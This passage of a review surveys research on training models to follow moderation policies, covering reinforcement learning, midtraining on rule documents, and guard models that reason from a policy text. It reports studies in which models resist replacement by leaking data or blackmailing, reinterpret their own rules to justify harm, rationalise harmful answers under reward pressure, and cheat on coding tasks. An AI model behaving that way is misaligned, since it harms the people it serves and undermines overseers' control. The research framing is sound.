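$$P(\text{violation} \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\text{violation} \mid r_i, x)$$

If four attempts at a post give scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.02, the average is 0.74, which reflects uncertainty that no single score shows. Scoring posts this way raised recall at 90% precision on Task2 by up to five points. But a single sample at the same randomness setting already gained three points over the model's most predictable answer, so the averaging itself added little.

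The second remedy changes the prompt so that the model gives an initial verdict, answers narrower questions (such as whether the content contains a link), and then gives a final verdict. On Task3, recall at 90% precision rose from 0.05, which was too low to be of much use, to 0.59.

The reward can also take confidence into account. For hateful memes, *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) rewarded the model for confident correct verdicts and penalised confident mistakes. On the smaller model, a standard measure of error in the probabilities fell from 0.590 to 0.283.

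Their experiments also show how much the preparation matters. Ordinary GRPO scored an F1 of 74.5 on the best-known meme dataset, no better than SFT on the labels (75.0), and its answers averaged 28 tokens. Mei and colleagues first trained the model to predict detailed labels, such as the type of attack, with a policy manual in the prompt. Running RL on those labels before introducing the yes/no question raised F1 to 78.4, and the confidence reward raised it to 81.1. When they prepared the model with SFT on yes/no labels instead, the same RL reached only 73.5. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports a smaller gain on hateful memes, from 0.78 to 0.80, with SFT first and a reward for the length of the reasoning.

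### BLM-Guard and short video adverts

The published system closest to a brand-safety application comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. In *BLM-Guard*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a finished model, to check adverts of 5 to 45 seconds against the platform's advertising rules. The model must name both the kind of risk, such as false marketing, and the specific violation, such as exaggerated income claims.

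BLM-Guard's training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 5,000 examples generated by a much larger model. For each example, the larger model used selected frames and a transcript of the speech to describe the advert, check for violations, analyse their causes and give a verdict. An additional loss pushed BLM-Guard's reasoning towards words that name the relevant violation.

The RL stage used GRPO with the sum of three rewards. The rule reward gives half a point for the right kind of risk and a full point if the specific violation is right too. The format reward checks the layout. For the critique reward, a separate guide model receives the reasoning, the correct labels and the moderation guidelines. It writes weighted principles for that case, such as whether the reasoning attributes the risk correctly, and scores the answer on each one.

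Strict accuracy in these results means getting both the risk and the specific violation right:

| Training | Strict accuracy | F1 for risky adverts | Consistency of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.701 | 0.680 | 0.642 |
| SFT on verdicts only | 0.648 | 0.732 | 0.412 |
| SFT on reasoning and verdicts, guided by the rules | 0.783 | 0.867 | 0.776 |
| The same, then RL with the rule reward | 0.801 | 0.894 | 0.781 |
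| The same, then RL with the critique reward as well | 0.914 | 0.969 | 0.845 |

Rule-guided SFT accounts for most of the improvement in F1. RL with the rule reward adds little, but the critique reward adds a lot. Part of the critique reward's effect may be unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. The guide model has the correct answer and gives full marks only when the conclusion is correct too, so the critique also increases the total reward for accuracy.

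The consistency scores are weaker evidence, because they come from a guide model much like the one that supplies the reward. The comparison with other companies' models is also hard to trust, because it gives two different figures for the untrained Qwen's recall on risky adverts (0.918 and 0.576). It puts BLM-Guard's recall on harmless adverts at 0.781, a figure an advertiser would want to confirm before using the model, since it would mean that more than one in five harmless adverts are wrongly flagged.

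Unlike Meta, Yang and colleagues chose adverts for RL that the model got wrong on all four attempts. Meta could drop such examples with almost no loss. One possible reason for the difference is that BLM-Guard's rewards give partial credit, so some wrong answers score higher than others, which gives GRPO a training signal.

### Does RL teach the rule?

Some researchers think RL mainly makes a model better at choosing among answers it could already produce. The best evidence comes from mathematics. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Qwen base model with an RL-trained version on 120 competition problems. With one attempt per problem, RL raised the success rate from 10.3% to 19.8%, but with 256 attempts, the two versions solved almost the same share, 61.6% and 61.4%.

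Zhang and colleagues also let the base model write the solutions but substituted the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions affected only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the improvement. RL had evidently changed a small number of decisions, each of which could change everything the model wrote afterwards. They caution that this doesn't settle whether RL can create new ways of reasoning.

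Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on Task2, comparing a model after SFT with the same model after SFT and RL. They measured pass@N, the chance that at least one of $N$ sampled verdicts is right, and maj@N, the chance that at least half of them are. RL raised maj@1, which is ordinary accuracy, from 0.72 to 0.82, and maj@32 from 0.77 to 0.83. The RL model's maj@N was also fairly close to the SFT model's pass@N, and they conclude that RL mostly improves selection.

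Pass@N is a poor measure of ability when there are only two possible verdicts. A model that guessed at random would almost always give at least one right answer in 32 tries. In mathematics, a model usually needs some skill to find the right answer even once.

The maj@N figures are more informative. Taking a majority vote among 32 verdicts from the SFT model raises accuracy from 0.72 to 0.77, about half the gain from RL, without further training but with 32 times the compute per post. If RL had only made the model give its usual verdict more often, the majority verdicts would have stayed the same. After RL, the majority verdicts were six points more accurate, so RL must have reversed the model's usual verdict on at least 6% of the posts.

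RL changed some of the model's judgements, but a changed verdict could reflect a better grasp of the rule or just the reviewers' habits. The accuracy reward can't separate the two because it is the same for any right verdict, however the model reached it. A more direct test would be to change the policy text after training, for instance by removing the forum's exception for reported insults, and see whether the verdict on comment 3 changes too.

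## Does it help to teach the rules before the model becomes an assistant?

Verdicts and rewards show which answers were right, but not why. The housing forum's moderators keep comment 3, which reports an insult, and remove comment 4, which quotes a grandfather to deliver one. They can explain why, but a training set of verdicts doesn't include their explanation.

Several laboratories have tried midtraining a model on documents that describe the rules and explain the reasons for them. The model then goes through the usual assistant training, including demonstrations of the behaviour the rules call for.

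### From a rulebook to a pile of documents

The developer gives the rules to an existing model, which writes thousands of documents about them in the style of ordinary web text, such as memos, blog posts and research papers. For the forum, one of them might be an invented newsletter:

> Last week we kept Dana's comment, although it contained the words "an idiot". Dana was repeating an insult to report it, and people who can't repeat what someone called them can't ask for help. We removed the comment about the grandfather because it used a quotation to insult someone.

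A base model trains on these documents with the pretraining loss, predicting every token. The documents vary in wording but keep the same rule, exceptions and reasons, which is meant to teach the model more than how to recite the rule.

The clearest demonstration is *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The researchers wrote two model specs, documents describing how a model should behave. Both contained the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. The researchers midtrained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

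The two models learned different values. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese conversations covered none of these subjects. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly, so the two kinds of training evidently work together.

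Li and colleagues then tested a more serious case, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, for instance by leaking confidential data. Their spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends don't excuse bad means. The demonstrations were simple one-question conversations, very different from the test.

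They compared this with a baseline taken from deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI introduced in 2024. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about its written rules before it answers, first through SFT on examples of such reasoning and then through RL. The baseline used only the SFT stage, so the full method might have done better. These are the rates of harmful action:

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
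|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning (the baseline) | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The documents made a large difference for Qwen2.5, the older model, and a modest one for Qwen3. Their benefit also depends on how many demonstrations the model gets. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to reach the same result. On Qwen3, training without the documents did as well once there were enough demonstrations with reasoning. Both approaches came close to zero harmful actions there, so a harder test might still show a difference.

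That saving excludes the documents. If a demonstration averages 500 tokens, 80,000 of them come to 40 million tokens, about as many as the documents contain. A developer who can generate good demonstrations cheaply may not save much data overall.

### Do the reasons matter?

The same researchers also compared three ways of writing a spec. The first contained only five core rules. The second added explanations of the values behind each rule, and the third instead added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. After the same amount of training, both longer specs led to fewer harmful actions than the core rules alone.

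The explanations were especially good at preventing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5, the rate was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3, it was 6%, 2% and 0%. For the housing forum, this suggests explaining why people may quote insults as well as listing when they may.

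However, a developer can put the reasons in the demonstrations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic dealt with similar behaviour in its own models. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI turned down a chance to misbehave, in situations much like those in the test, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

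A much smaller set of conversations, in which the user rather than the AI faced a dilemma and asked for advice, gave even better results. A model drafted each reply, then rewrote it using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Training on the rewritten replies reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. The experiment is good evidence that reasons help, but because it didn't require midtraining, it weakens the case that they have to come before the assistant stages.

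### When the demonstrations point the other way

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for conditions where the method fails. They trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on up to a billion tokens of documents. To limit the influence of what the models already knew, they invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Some documents described clerks who follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, and others clerks who maximise profit.

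The models then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and the profit motive favoured the same crew. On new cases where the two conflicted, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. So far, this matches the cheese experiment.

Next, the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. These few thousand sentences had more effect than the 190 million tokens of documents. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit only 46% of the time.

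The 164 replacements made up 2% of the demonstrations, but they were the only ones that distinguished between the two motives. A forum's records would normally include many correct decisions too, so this result doesn't show that 2% of wrong labels would ruin a forum's model. But it suggests that documents can't make up for bad demonstrations of a rare exception. If moderators have decided only 20 cases about quoted insults and got most of them wrong, the newsletter probably won't fix the model's behaviour.

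Asking the model about the rules wouldn't reveal the problem either, because in conversation the model that had stopped following the charter described and endorsed it about as readily as the one that still followed it.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in the demonstrations, which covered five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The improvement shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. In a second setting, an invented version of Python, compliance with undemonstrated rules fell during fine-tuning.

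These tasks are simple and artificial, and the researchers ran most of the experiments only once. They also note that the leading laboratories may have better recipes. Still, midtraining would be most useful for a domain's unwritten or rarely used rules, and the evidence that it works for them is weak.

### What later training does to the effect

A developer's midtraining helps only if its effects last through all later training. Published results on whether they last differ depending on what the later training rewarded, which is why the results can look contradictory.

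Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, which cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, they found that the effect lasted through RL, with a small Claude model midtrained on the documents still outperforming a version without them. But the RL tasks were also about harmlessness, so they pushed in the same direction as the documents. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but it also used better demonstrations and more varied RL tasks, so the improvement in those models can't be credited to the documents alone.

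OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, compared three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 340 million tokens of stories, articles and papers in which AIs behave well, another on documents in which AIs behave badly, and the third on no such documents. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. This later training was mostly unrelated to the documents.

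On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the one without documents. On tests of agents using tools, the three averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so these models lacked the demonstrations that Li and colleagues found necessary. The documents were also stories about AI behaviour rather than explanations of a set of rules. The study gives reason to doubt midtraining on its own, but it doesn't test midtraining combined with demonstrations.

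The hardest case is later training that rewards breaking the rules. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught a constitution to gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They trained it on documents, then on answers produced with the constitution in the prompt, and finally with RL against a judge that checked compliance. One of the constitution's rules was to avoid helping anyone cause serious harm.

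They then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new disguised requests, compared with 60% for the models trained on the constitution. By 120 steps there was little difference. Continuing to reward adherence to the constitution on some other prompts slowed the increase, but the rate of harmful answers still reached 65%. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm was about as resistant, so the delay didn't come from that rule in particular.

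Models trained on the constitution were more likely to reason that their rules did not apply before giving a harmful answer, for example because a home-made blade is "just a small weapon". They did this before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. The reasons in the constitution made little difference. Models trained on bare rules, on rules justified as belonging to the constitution, and on rules derived from American interests all gave harmful answers to a similar extent.

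This doesn't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues' findings about explanations. They tested models in new situations without rewarding misbehaviour, whereas Khursheed and colleagues directly pressured models to misbehave. America's interests are also an odd reason for being honest, and the researchers trained only one model on each constitution. The safest reading is that good reasons help a model extend a rule to new cases but offer little protection once training rewards breaking it.

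Some traits did survive RL that rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The constitution-trained models learned to cheat at programming, but they still cheated about half as often as the original on a set of written tasks. Similarly, if an advertiser trains a copywriting model on its brand standard and later rewards the model for clicks, the model may follow the standard less closely where it affects the click rate and keep following it elsewhere.

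### The nearest case to a domain norm

These experiments all concern an AI's own conduct or an artificial preference, not the content norms of a forum or an advertiser. The closest test of a single neglected norm is *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), from a small research group called Compassion Aligned Machine Learning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh wanted a model to consider animal welfare when giving advice. Developers mostly leave this subject out of post-training, much as they leave out any one advertiser's standard.

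They generated roughly 3,000 documents, such as policy memos and institutional reports, that treat animal welfare as a normal part of good decisions. For comparison, they generated a similar number of question-and-answer pairs with compassionate answers. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each set and tested both on 26 questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife management and research ethics. A judge model marked the answers on up to 13 criteria, including whether they offered practical ways to reduce harm. Both models then received ordinary instruction training that had nothing to do with animals:

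| Stage | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| After animal-welfare training | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| After 2,500 ordinary examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| After 5,000 ordinary examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The impressive result in the first row comes from an unfair comparison, because the documents supplied about 27 times as much relevant training as the answers (5.12 million tokens against 0.19 million). Kutasov and colleagues made a better-matched comparison by rewriting each document about Anthropic's constitution as a reply to a user's question. Models trained on the documents learned the constitution's contents better than models trained on the replies, but did only slightly better on open-ended questions about their values.

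The later rows are less encouraging. The document-trained model lost 29 points over the first 2,500 ordinary examples, while the other model lost nothing, and after 5,000 the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. Yet in a summary of the work, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) call the document-trained values "substantially more durable". Both models' scores rose between the second and third rows, during training that never mentioned animals, so the test seems to measure general skill at answering questions as well as concern for animals.

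The experiment started from a finished model, so it is technically further fine-tuning on documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that this order of training may explain why their effect faded, while earlier work that started from base models found lasting effects. In their other experiments, documents worked better when they described compassion as typical of AI assistants than when they discussed only animal welfare. The choice of model to write the documents also mattered. With identical instructions, documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, and documents from each of two other models led to about 38%, although each figure comes from a single training run.

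### Two moderation models built in stages

Two Chinese companies have built content moderation models by adding domain material at several stages of training. In the early stages, they mostly used labelled images, captions and worked decisions, not essays about why the rules exist.

*Xuanwu* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model, with about 2 billion parameters, that the social media company Hello Group built by joining an existing image encoder to an existing Qwen language model. Pretraining used about 18.6 million examples of images with text. Midtraining used another 2.8 million: 1.75 million repeated earlier general material to limit forgetting, 646,000 concerned moderation, 257,000 concerned disguised spam, and the rest taught the model to follow instructions. The company then used about 8.4 million examples for SFT and 810,000 for RL with GRPO.

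These are the average scores after each stage, in per cent:

| Test | After pretraining | After midtraining | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation (recall) | 57.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Reading disguised text in images (recall) | 63.8 | 75.4 | 82.8 |
| General tests with images | 62.3 | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| General tests with text only | 52.0 | 56.1 | 58.4 |

Nearly all the improvement in moderation came before the assistant stages, and SFT and RL added nothing. They did help the model read disguised text, mainly through RL, which raised recall from 76.4% to 82.8%. The finished model's general scores are close to those of InternVL 3.5, a general-purpose model of the same size that scored 64.3% with images and 59.0% with text alone.

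Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version that received the same moderation examples later, so the table can't show that the early timing helped. Ordinary SFT on 646,000 labelled examples might have worked just as well. The moderation score is also easy to inflate, because the model answered a separate yes/no question for each category, and always answering yes would give a recall of 100%.

Alibaba's models are larger, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and start from the company's general Qwen3-VL models. *Yuvion VL* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes three training stages. The first trains the model on captions that connect images to risky concepts, such as a banned organisation's emblem. The second uses SFT on moderation tasks, then shows the model groups of similar images with different correct verdicts so that it learns what separates them. The third adds written reasoning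 through SFT and RL.

The training data includes real moderation decisions, expert knowledge about laws and symbols, deliberately disguised violations, and general material to limit forgetting. Other models receive a question and its recorded answer, then generate the reasoning that connects them. If two models independently reject the answer, a person checks it.

On 12 tests of content safety and online shopping rules, the score of the 32B version without written reasoning rose from 65.7% to 76.9%. Some of the largest gains should count for less, though, because the team had trained on other examples from the same test sets. These include a set of harmful-object images, where the score rose from 46.8% to 98.9%, and a test of unsafe requests, where it rose from 74.7% to 100%.

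Across 23 general tests, the same model's average fell from 83.6% to 81.0%. Alibaba had set a three-point limit on such losses. The 8B reasoning version seems to have exceeded that limit, as its average fell from 81.7% to 78.1%.

The first stage's contribution is hard to determine because the team's ablations (experiments that remove one part of the training) cover only the later stages. RL raised the average safety score from 84.2% to 85.6%, so most of the improvement must have come earlier. The team used just 6% of the RL data and matched the result of training on all of it, by concentrating on examples where the model's answers varied and moving from easier to harder ones.

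The training had mixed effects on the model's ability to apply revised rules, which Alibaba tested by putting changed review standards in the prompt. With the training, the 32B version without reasoning improved from 77.6% to 87.7% on Chinese text but fell from 58.6% to 48.3% on Chinese items with images. The version with reasoning improved on both. Rules learned early may make new ones harder to apply, at least when the model answers without reasoning first.

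### Who can do this?

Midtraining on rules can require very little computing. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so 41 million tokens and 32 billion weights require about $8 \times 10^{18}$ operations. One H100 GPU at 40% of its top speed would take roughly six hours, although the job would need several GPUs to fit in memory. Even Xuanwu's whole training run took only about 3,500 GPU-hours, or $7,000 at two dollars an hour. Hello Group's millions of examples would be much harder for a smaller organisation to obtain than the computing time.

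Skilled labour is another obstacle. Google DeepMind's first attempts to use the method on Gemini 3 Flash took many weeks of staff time and failed, often because the model lost general abilities. The team eventually improved results on most of its tests, with little loss of ability. It suspects that starting from a pretrained checkpoint helped, because a finished model could lose the conversational skills it had already learned. Fine-tuning on demonstrations, by contrast, improved results on every alignment test.

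Even then, the examples needed careful checking. In one early attempt, the team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, but the model asked for clarification even about 1 + 1. Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask every time. A forum could make the same mistake if all its documents describe removing insults.

A laboratory that trains its own models can add the documents before its normal post-training. A customer of a closed model has no access to the base checkpoint, so it can't do this. Anyone who starts from an open base model has to train it to be an assistant themselves. Baines and colleagues did this with 100 million tokens of public instruction data, which produced a basic assistant without the reasoning or preference training that commercial models receive.

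They also tried a shortcut called grafting. They midtrained a base model, calculated how much each weight had changed, and added those changes to the finished version of the same model:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{finished}} + \big(W_{\text{midtrained}} - W_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Grafting keeps the developer's post-training and requires only the two public checkpoints. After SFT on the ambiguous demonstrations, the grafted model followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control. This effect was weaker than in the models trained through the stages in order. When the researchers replaced SFT with RL without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points.

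A platform that already trains its own moderation model could reasonably try adding documents about its rules to the training data. For a single forum, the extra work seems hard to justify. Its moderators already have past decisions for most of their rules, and they can add the reasons to those examples without having to work with a base model.

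## Can a model learn to follow any policy it is given?

Most of the methods described so far train one set of rules into a model's weights, so changing a rule requires retraining. The alternative is to train the model to apply policy texts in general, then supply the relevant text with each request.

To learn to follow any policy it is given, a model needs training examples in which the policy text varies and the correct answers vary with it. If every example contains the same text, the model can ignore it and learn from the labels alone. For example, the housing forum allows comment 3, which reports an insult, but a forum without that exception would remove it. When a model trains on both versions, the comment is the same and only the policy text determines which answer is correct.

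### Training on many sets of rules

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to a model that generates text. The operator writes a "safety config" describing what the model may produce and puts it in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions).

The researchers took about 40,000 prompts and sorted them into eight kinds of risk, such as violence. A config can allow any of the 256 subsets of these eight, and ten templates turn the subsets into 2,560 possible texts. They paired each prompt with four configs, only some of which allowed everything the prompt called for.

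GPT-4o and a copy with most of its refusals removed then wrote several answers to each prompt. A judge model listed the risks in each answer and checked whether it addressed the request. The answer's error was

$$E = \alpha\, n_{\text{allowed}} + \beta\, n_{\text{disallowed}} + \gamma\, u, \qquad \alpha < \gamma < \beta$$

where the two counts are the kinds of allowed and disallowed risk in the answer, and $u$ is 1 if it fails to address the request. Suppose a games company allows violence but not sexual content, and the penalties are 0.1, 3 and 1. A duel scene has an error of 0.1, a refusal 1, and a scene with both a duel and sex 3.1. Training therefore favours the duel over the refusal, and the refusal over the third answer. Ordinary safety training might well teach a model to refuse the duel too.

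The resulting 122,000 pairs provided data for SFT and then DPO. The figures are the percentages of helpful answers that followed or broke the config. The new configs involve three kinds of risk that the researchers held out of training.

| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Familiar configs: kept / broke | New configs: kept / broke |
|---|---|---|
| Config in the prompt | 23.7 / 2.0 | 14.7 / 2.9 |
| Config and five examples | 28.6 / 1.8 | 20.2 / 3.0 |
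| After SFT | 47.5 / 17.2 | 40.4 / 15.8 |
| After SFT and DPO | 52.0 / 5.2 | 42.8 / 8.0 |

Training produced far more useful answers that followed the rules, but also more that broke them. The untrained model rarely broke a config's rules, partly because it gave so few helpful answers. An advertiser may still prefer a model that refuses too often, since a refusal wastes one request, while a bad advert might run.

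The new configs were still lists of risk categories, so the test was fairly close to the training. A smaller test used five detailed scenarios written by people, including one for a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions whose rules ban alcohol. When a user asked for a story about someone opening a bar, the trained model had the character serve juice, coffee and tea. Human reviewers found that 77% of the model's answers to this test's 200 prompts were helpful and followed the rules, while 8% were helpful but broke them. The model's average score on four general tests fell by only 0.9 points.

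### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models with downloadable weights that it fine-tuned from its gpt-oss models. They take a policy and a piece of content, reason in writing, and return a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) traces the approach to an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which the company trained with reinforcement learning by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

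OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the models with their predecessors. In the first test below, a model receives several policies at once and scores only if its verdict is correct under every policy.

| Model | All policies right | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
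| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

The 46.3% score comes from a strict measure, which counts an item as correct only if the model is right on every policy. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of policies per item. If there were five, and errors were independent, the larger model would be right about 86% of the time on each policy, up from 80% before training. The gains on the two public datasets were smaller, at 2.5 to 4.2 points. The internal test probably resembles the training data more closely.

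OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model that reasons from a policy. The reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner examines, but in some launches safety reasoning has still taken up to 16% of the total computing power.

The policy text needs careful writing too. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends 400 to 600 tokens, including definitions, criteria for both verdicts and four to six borderline examples. It warns against words like "generally" and tells authors to state which rule takes precedence in a conflict. Each extra policy in the prompt slightly lowers accuracy. An advertiser that wanted all 12 GARM categories would therefore have to choose between a prompt of several thousand tokens and 12 separate requests.

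### The effect on gpt-oss as a chatbot

OpenAI advises against using these models as chatbots, but it tested them as chatbots because anyone can download them. The results are rare public evidence of how this kind of training affects a model's other behaviour. Scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | 120b before | 120b after | 20b before | 20b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in 14 languages | 81.3 | 80.9 | 75.7 | 76.8 |
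| Safe answers: threatening harassment | 83.2 | 76.7 | 81.9 | 77.8 |
| Safe answers: intent to self-harm | 95.0 | 86.4 | 89.3 | 83.5 |
| Safe answers: personal data | 88.8 | 92.5 | 92.1 | 90.6 |
| Withholding a phrase the system message forbids | 91.2 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 64.2 |
| Withholding a phrase the developer forbids | 90.9 | 78.9 | 66.1 | 43.9 |
| Protecting a password in the system message | 96.5 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 93.0 |
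| Avoiding stereotypes in ambiguous questions | 87 | 93 | 79 | 91 |

Multilingual knowledge barely changed at the highest reasoning setting, shown here, and improved at the lowest. But on the harder of OpenAI's two tests of harmful requests, each model's score fell in nine of 11 categories. OpenAI calls the losses minor, but the larger model's rate of unsafe answers in the self-harm intent category rose from 5% to nearly 14%. OpenAI gives no sample sizes for these tests, so some smaller changes may be noise.

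The phrase and password tests measure how well a model follows the instruction hierarchy, in which the system message should override the developer's instructions, and the developer's the user's. OpenAI doesn't know why most of these scores fell. A forum that wants one AI to moderate posts and another to answer its members would be wise not to use the same tuned model for both.

### Does the verdict depend on the policy text?

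A model can score well on a moderation test without using the policy text, because most violent or abusive posts break most policies. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested for this by deleting only the rule that a piece of content had broken, which made "safe" the correct verdict. An untuned Qwen model with 4 billion parameters switched to "safe" 64% of the time, and 82% of the time when it reasoned first. DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically to apply custom policies, switched only 36% of the time. Reordering the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

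The researchers conclude that DynaGuard's training eroded its ability to reason about policies. They may be right, but they didn't run these tests on the model DynaGuard was trained from, so the comparison can't show whether that ability declined during training.

Images raise the same problem. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that LlavaGuard's developers advertised it as configurable but trained and tested it under one policy. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, built a test of 265 images, nearly all of which are acceptable under some policies and not others. Its categories include regulated goods and brand safety. Half the correct answers are "block", so a model that blocked everything would get an F1 of 67. The researchers therefore also measured how often a model judged the same image correctly under both of two policies that require different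 verdicts.

All these scores are percentages. "Familiar" means that PolicyShiftGuard had trained on the policies, though not on the images.

| Model | Accuracy: familiar / new policies | Both verdicts right: familiar / new policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.5 / 50.7 | 9.5 / 0.0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6 / 51.6 | 10.8 / 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1 / 78.3 | 45.4 / 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3 / 69.9 | 73.8 / 70.4 |

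PolicyShiftGuard started from the Qwen model in the first row. After ordinary SFT, it trained on 1,908 pairs of prompts that had the same image but opposite correct verdicts. An additional loss compared the model's score $s$ for blocking image $x$ under the strict policy and the lenient one:

$$\max\big(0,\; m - [\,s(\text{block} \mid x, c_{\text{strict}}) - s(\text{block} \mid x, c_{\text{lenient}})\,]\big)$$

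This loss falls to zero once the strict policy's score is higher by at least the margin $m$. Without the loss, average F1 dropped from 76.9 to 59.2, even though the model trained on the same pairs. Other teams also keep the content fixed and vary the policy. *SingGuard* (2026) relabels each example under edited rules, and *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also reorders and renumbers the rules so that a model can't rely on their position.

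PolicyShiftGuard is much better than its starting model, but its results on new policies are the better test of whether it can follow any policy it is given. Gemini, with no special training, was more accurate on those policies. PolicyShiftGuard was better at changing its verdict when the policy changed, and it is much faster, taking 0.16 seconds per image compared with about 6 seconds for Gemini.

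### Exceptions and unfamiliar terms

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance, tests models on more complicated policies. It has three policies for each of 1,000 synthetic conversations between a user and a chatbot. The simplest has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in all. The third has about 33 rules and a similar structure, but its rules use invented concepts that the policy text defines. A model must list exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, usually five to seven.

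| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Part of the decline is due to the number of rules. If GPT-5.5 judged each rule correctly 96.2% of the time, with independent errors, it would get every rule right in about 54% of cases with 16 rules and 33% with 29. The measured drop is no worse than that, so exceptions may add little difficulty for GPT-5.5. The invented concepts clearly add difficulty, because the same calculation gives 28% for 33 rules and GPT-5.5 got 12.9%.

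The safeguard model's performance fell much more than the extra rules would explain. It did far better when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and gathered the relevant context for it. Its main difficulty seems to be keeping track of how the rules in a long policy interact. Asking about each rule separately avoids most of the problem but takes about 29 requests per conversation.

When models got exceptions wrong, they often applied them too readily, after finding one phrase that seemed to match. The quotation marks in comment 4 could easily cause the same mistake.

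The benchmark has no human baseline. Its answer key comes from a majority vote of other models, with experts checking a sample. If 1% of the answers in the key were wrong, a perfect judge would match it on only about 75% of the lists with 29 rules. Applying a forum's six rules is also easier than any of these tests. Newer models may well score higher.

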